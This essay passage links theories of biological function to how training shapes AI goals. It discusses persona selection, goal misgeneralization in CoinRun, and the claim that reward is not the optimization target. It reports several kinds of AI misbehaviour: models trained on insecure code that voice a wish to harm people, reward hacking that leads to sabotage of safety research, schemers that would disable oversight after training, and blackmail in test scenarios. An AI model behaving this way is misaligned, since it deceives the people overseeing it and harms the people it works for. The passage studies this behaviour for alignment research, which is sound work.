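Their evidence includes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code that people had asked for. The model also began to express a desire to harm human beings, but not when the training prompts had explicitly asked for insecure code. According to the persona selection model, training makes the Assistant more like whoever would have written the training answers. Someone who secretly adds flaws is probably careless or malicious, while someone who adds them on request is just following instructions.

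Some invented numbers make the reasoning clearer. Suppose the network starts out treating the Assistant as 90% likely to be a careful character, 9% likely to be careless and 1% likely to be malicious. Their chances of adding a flaw that nobody asked for are 0.1%, 5% and 50%. The network then trains on an answer that contains such a flaw. If it revises each character's share in the way that a scientist revises the probabilities of rival hypotheses, then

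new share = old share × (this character's chance ÷ the average chance).

The average chance is 1.04%, so the shares become about 9%, 43% and 48%. If the prompt had asked for the flaw and all three characters had been equally likely to supply it, the shares wouldn't have changed.

Frank's point that this kind of revision has the same form as natural selection applies here too. The characters also compete, since their shares add up to 100% and one can gain only if another loses. The competing characters are already in the model. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which found an internal feature that becomes more active after this kind of harmful training. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and the researchers could increase or reduce the model's bad behaviour by turning the feature up or down.

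If the persona selection model is right, later training is more like selection among variants than it would seem from gradient descent alone. Gradient descent changes one set of weights, but those weights contain many characters, and a change can favour one over the others. This is clearest in reinforcement learning, where the model may answer the same question bluntly on one attempt and flatteringly on another, and training reinforces the manner that scores higher.

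The comparison is weaker when the training answers come from outside the model. A zebra survives because its stripes kept flies away, but in the example, the malicious character's share rose because it *would* have written the flawed code. No character in the network had actually written any.

The losing characters don't disappear either. Marks and colleagues describe research in which emotional conversations made models drift away from their usual Assistant behaviour, and a user can ask a model to play a villain. The connection between the Assistant's part in a conversation and a certain character outlasts rival connections, much as the rat's brain kept one synapse and lost another.

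Selection also depends on which characters are in the training text. Marks and colleagues point out that few characters in fiction are comfortable with being switched off or having no lasting memory, and recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems. They cite an experiment in which more descriptions of badly behaved AI in pre-training led to worse behaviour in the finished model. But later training also refines the chosen character through ordinary gradual adjustment, which may give the Assistant traits that none of the original characters had.

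If training selects among characters, it can also produce traits that it didn't favour. In the insecure-code experiment, statements about wanting to harm people never lowered the model's loss during training. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* writing flawed code and, at most, selection *of* malice. The malicious remarks would then be a side effect, like the heart's thumping sound, rather than a function.

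Yet no one could have predicted those remarks by asking only what that model had been selected to do, though someone might have expected them by asking what sort of character writes such code. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour can be predicted this way. Models also make mistakes that few people would make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the network simulating the Assistant imperfectly, but they leave open whether some of a model's goal-directed behaviour comes from outside the Assistant.

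## Can one training history fit several goals?

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it, with a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward. The game generates its levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

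The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put it at random places in new levels. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they mostly ignored the coin and ran on to the right-hand end.

An agent that ignores the coin can still hit it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a rerun in which the trained agent touched the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

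Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, which predicts future reward, gave its highest predictions just before the wall, and these hardly changed when the coin was missing. The same training had led one part of the system to move the agent right and another to assign high value to reaching the wall, and the coin had little influence on either.

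Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so more often helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to go for coins anywhere when the coin's position varied only within the rightmost fifth of each training level.

### Why the rewards could not separate the goals

In its simplest form, this kind of training plays through a level and then changes the weights by

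learning rate × total reward × (the direction that makes the moves just played more likely).

The developer's idea of the goal affects this calculation only through the reward. Suppose a second developer had written a program that gave 10 points for reaching the right-hand end. If reaching the end always meant touching the coin, both programs would have given the same reward for every attempt. With the same starting weights and random numbers, they would have produced exactly the same network.

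An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the right-hand end would also earn equal reward on these levels. Something other than reward must therefore determine which one training produces, such as which goal is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines training as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both in all the conditions it covers. The paper proves that if a training method may produce any agent that does well in such conditions, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof assumes that the method doesn't favour some successful agents over others. Real methods do, and Langosco and colleagues got similar behaviour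 each time they repeated the training from a different random start. The theorem therefore shows that rewards can leave the goal undetermined, but it doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn.

A few levels that separate the goals may not be enough either. If the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs right can still earn 99% of the possible reward, and training may stop before it corrects the agent's behavior in the remaining 1%. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested this with three games about a mouse in a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the intended goal only when levels that separate the goals made up about 10% of the total in two of the games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

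### What was the running for?

Like the frog's detector, the CoinRun agent's running has several candidate functions. It could be for reaching the coin, reaching the right-hand end of the level or getting the reward.

Millikan's approach favours the coin as the goal, because running right was rewarded only when there was a coin at the end. On Neander's approach, what a state represents depends on what the system responds to. The critic hardly responds to the coin, so its high predictions would represent the end of the level. Someone following Goode and Griffiths's reasoning would say that the coin mattered only because it brought reward, so the running was for reward. But then everything any agent learns by reinforcement would be for reward. The CoinRun agent also saw only the pixels on the screen, while the reward went to the training program.

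As with the frog, these answers can fit the same history. The agent ran right and reached the coin, the game gave it 10 points, and the training program made running right more likely.

Sober's distinction rules out the wall as a candidate. The game gives a reward for touching the coin, and would do so even if the wall weren't there. The wall is therefore like the green colour of the balls in Sober's toy, which only accompanied the property that mattered. Running right, however, was the means of reaching the coin, so there is a good case that training favoured it because it reached coins.

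By the same reasoning, the second developer's program favoured the running because it reached the end, which is what the program rewarded. The two networks have identical weights and will run past the same coins, but only the first is failing to do what its running is for. If this is right, the history settles the function, but knowing the function doesn't help predict what either network will do.

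### A function that nobody pursues

People feel sexual desire partly because it led their ancestors to have children. Many people act on it while using contraception. A biologist can say that the desire has the function of producing children, but that doesn't mean these people are trying to have children and doing it badly.

It's easy to run together two conclusions about CoinRun:

- The history doesn't determine whether the running was for coins or for the right-hand end. An agent that runs past a coin then hasn't clearly failed at anything.
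- The history does determine that the running was for coins, but the agent doesn't pursue them. It has then failed by the standard that its history set, while succeeding at what it was trying to do.

If the first conclusion is right, further training on levels that separate the goals could give the running a more definite function. If the second is right, researchers have to test the agent's behaviour or study its weights to find out what it pursues, because studying the old training levels more closely won't reveal it.

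Another of Langosco and colleagues' games shows how a means can become the thing an agent pursues. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though the extra keys were useless.

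A historical theory can try to accommodate such cases. Papineau holds that a desire is for the most immediate effect it has as a whole, which for sexual desire is presumably sex and not children. The same rule might give the CoinRun agent the goal of going right. But this brings the theory closer to describing what the agent already does, which leaves less room for the agent to have a goal it fails to achieve.

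### Does a trained system want its reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a well-trained system need not want reward above all, even though training strengthens whatever earns reward. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

In his example, someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a trash can. The reward strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. It would strengthen thoughts about reward only if those thoughts had helped produce the action. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it may have no reason to, because it has learned to care about trash.

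Turner also argues that if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. The same argument applies to CoinRun. Similarly, evolution selected animals for fitness without producing animals that care mainly about fitness. So the fact that training selects for reward isn't enough to show that the trained system wants reward.

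Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, which directly make rewarded actions more likely, as in the formula above. The writer Gwern, cited in the online forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, objects that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Q-learning, for instance, picks the action with the highest estimated reward. Turner accepts that, under certain conditions, some methods will provably find whatever brings the most reward. He thinks real agents won't meet those conditions, because an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

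Language models are harder to fit into this account because their pre-training includes a great deal of text about reward. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner mentioned in the essay that he hadn't yet tried to analyse the effect of pre-training.

### Three ways to do well in training

The behavioral selection model, a proposal from December 2025, is a way to work out which motivations would survive training. It starts with "cognitive patterns", meaning any computations inside an AI that affect what it does. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it expects to lead to some outcome. The next step is to draw a diagram of what the AI's actions cause. For a model that writes programs, a simplified version is

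actions → tests passed and good ratings → reward → influence after training → long-term results.

"Influence after training" means that the pattern still helps to determine what the AI does once people are using it. To judge how strongly training favours a motivation, one works out which actions it would choose and how far these would lead, along the arrows, to its having that influence. Motivations of three kinds can do equally well:

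| What the system is after | Why it scores well in training | What it may do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or influence after training | It aims directly at being selected, or at what causes this | Whatever still gets it reward or influence |
| Some distant end, such as paperclips | It has to get through training before it can pursue that end | Try to gain power, for example by disabling oversight |
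| A mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing users | Together the drives produce the same high-scoring answers | This depends on the particular drives |

A system in the second row is called a schemer. At their best, all three kinds of system would do the same things in training, including cheating wherever that earns more reward, so their rewards would not reveal which kind they were. Which kind appears would depend partly on what the network was like before training and on which motivations are simplest for it to learn. There are far more possible distant ends than ways of seeking reward, which some people take as a reason to expect schemers. But that difference in number is weak evidence unless we also know which motivations networks tend to learn.

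Developers could try to separate some of these motivations by credibly offering a high reward for something harmful. A system that wanted reward would accept, but one that wanted influence after training might refuse, because accepting would show the developers that it needed retraining. A schemer might refuse for the same reason, so a refusal would be hard to interpret.

Schemers are also awkward for the selected-effects theory. The paperclips would be made only after training, so they can't be among the past effects that explain why training kept the motivation. Training kept it because it led to high-scoring behaviour, and would keep a desire for reward for the same reason. The theory therefore seems to give both motivations the same function, although it matters a great deal which one the system has. A selected-effects theorist could borrow Papineau's answer about unfamiliar desires,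 which still needs work even for human beings, and say that the schemer combines concepts that got their contents elsewhere, perhaps in pre-training.

The original account of the behavioral selection model acknowledges some gaps. Real systems don't behave perfectly in training, and may never try a cheat that would have been rewarded. What a system learns early can also affect what it tries later, so a system penalised for a crude cheat may never discover a subtler one that works. A later clarification adds that the model leaves out how an AI might change its own motivations by reflecting on them, and that this could matter most. It also predicts that AI systems will influence one another, somewhat as human culture shapes what people want.

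### Cheating with permission

Reward hacking means getting reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to do this also began to sabotage safety research and to reason about harmful goals. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but didn't misbehave more widely.

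In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with a different model and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. In five training runs without permission to cheat, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, which included a chance to frame a colleague for breaking the law. With permission to cheat, models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Another team that tried to replicate the original result found no measurable benefit from giving permission, so the effect may depend on the model or the details of the training.

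Others have used the same method, called inoculation prompting, with blunter instructions, such as requests in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) for a solution that passes the given test but fails on most other inputs.

In these experiments, training rewarded cheating whether or not it was permitted. If the function of the cheating is whatever it did that earned reward, then its function in both groups was to pass the tests. Yet the group that cheated without permission became much more dangerous than the other. The persona selection model would explain this difference by the kind of character who cheats without permission.

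Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission in advance, by training it before the reinforcement learning on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to speak favourably of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved *more* than models without this preparation, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55, so its stated opinion of cheating was a poor predictor of what it would learn from cheating.

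### The same action for different reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied the model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar stories in which the AI resisted temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new stories in which the AI also resisted but more often discussed its ethical reasons. Training on the best set of these reduced the rate to about 3%.

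The two sets of stories differed somewhat as training, as well as in their results. The loss measured how well the model predicted the whole text, so the second set trained it to give reasons as well as to resist. But describing both sets only as "training the model to resist temptation" would have left out the difference that mattered.

Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave advice, produced the same improvement. Training directly on the tempting situations produced a narrower change. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this direct training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic never trained on the tempting situations.

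Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a language model on different sets of documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other explained them by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

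No answer about cheese had a lower loss because it was thrifty or patriotic, so training at that stage didn't select *for* either value. The earlier documents affected what the model learned from the conversations, but not which answers were favoured in training on them. The wider history is good evidence about what such a model will do, but a list of the effects that training favoured leaves out much of that history.

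### Old goals that last

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for rules that connect a whole training history to later behaviour. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then had each agent choose between two objects, using all 276 possible pairs.

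Nothing in training had required these choices to be consistent, but they mostly were. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, though in a similar test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

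Goals from the first stage often lasted through the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises those values until the goal object reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4 and that all features are equally easy to learn. An agent that trains on a red cross ends with a value of 2 for red and 2 for crosses. It then trains on a red diamond, which already has a value of 2 because it is red. Training has to add only 2 more, split equally between the two features:

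| Feature | After the red cross | After the red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 |
| Diamond | 0 | 1 |

The red diamond now has a value of 4, as it should, but the red cross has a value of 5. If the agent goes for one of them, this simple version predicts that it will choose the cross about 73% of the time, even though its latest training was entirely about diamonds. A modern-history theorist, who looks only at the most recent selection, might therefore name the wrong goal.

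In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others. Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, and it then made good predictions about agents with two. The predictions were worse when they left out the first stage, but nearly as good as the full model's when they left out only the order of the stages, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

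### Running the training again

Developers can rerun training from a saved copy of a network with one thing changed, and even with the same random numbers, whereas nobody can rerun the frog's evolution with bees added to its ancestral ponds.

Moving the coin after training helps to show what the finished agent pursues. To investigate how the agent came to pursue it, developers can rerun training with the coin moved. The runs with a randomly placed coin in 2% of levels suggest that agents learned to ignore the coin because it had always been in the same place. Developers could also hide the coin throughout training and reward the agent for reaching the spot where the coin would have been. If the agent learned to run right just as before, the sight of the coin probably had little to do with the original result. Sober suggested this kind of test for the heart, muffling its thump while letting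 it pump.

However, a rerun can't give the original agent a different past. An agent that learns to seek randomly placed coins has its own training history, and its success doesn't show that the first agent had coins as its goal. If the first agent's history didn't determine which goal it had, the rerun shows only what a different history would have determined. Rerunning all of a large language model's training would also be very expensive, which is one reason researchers tend to repeat only a later stage or use a smaller model.

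Each rerun separates only the goals that someone thought to separate. Langosco and colleagues could tell "go right" from "go to the wall" because they thought of making the wall permeable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues automated part of this search. While the mouse is learning, a second program looks for mazes in which it scores much lower than it could, and trains it on them. A mouse that always runs to the corner does badly whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so it gets more mazes of that kind without anyone having to identify the corner as the problem. In this game, the method worked when only 1% of the original mazes separated the two goals, which was too few for ordinary training. It was less reliable when such mazes were rarer, or when the program's estimate of how well the mouse could have done was inaccurate.

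It also requires a reward that is correct in the mazes that separate the goals. That is easy with cheese, but Friedl and colleagues give an example in which it isn't. Suppose an AI learns to judge whether programs are correct from an engineer's verdicts, and every verdict in training is right. The AI may have learned to recognise correct programs or to predict the engineer's verdicts. To separate these goals, the developers would need programs that the engineer misjudges, and someone else who knows the right answer.
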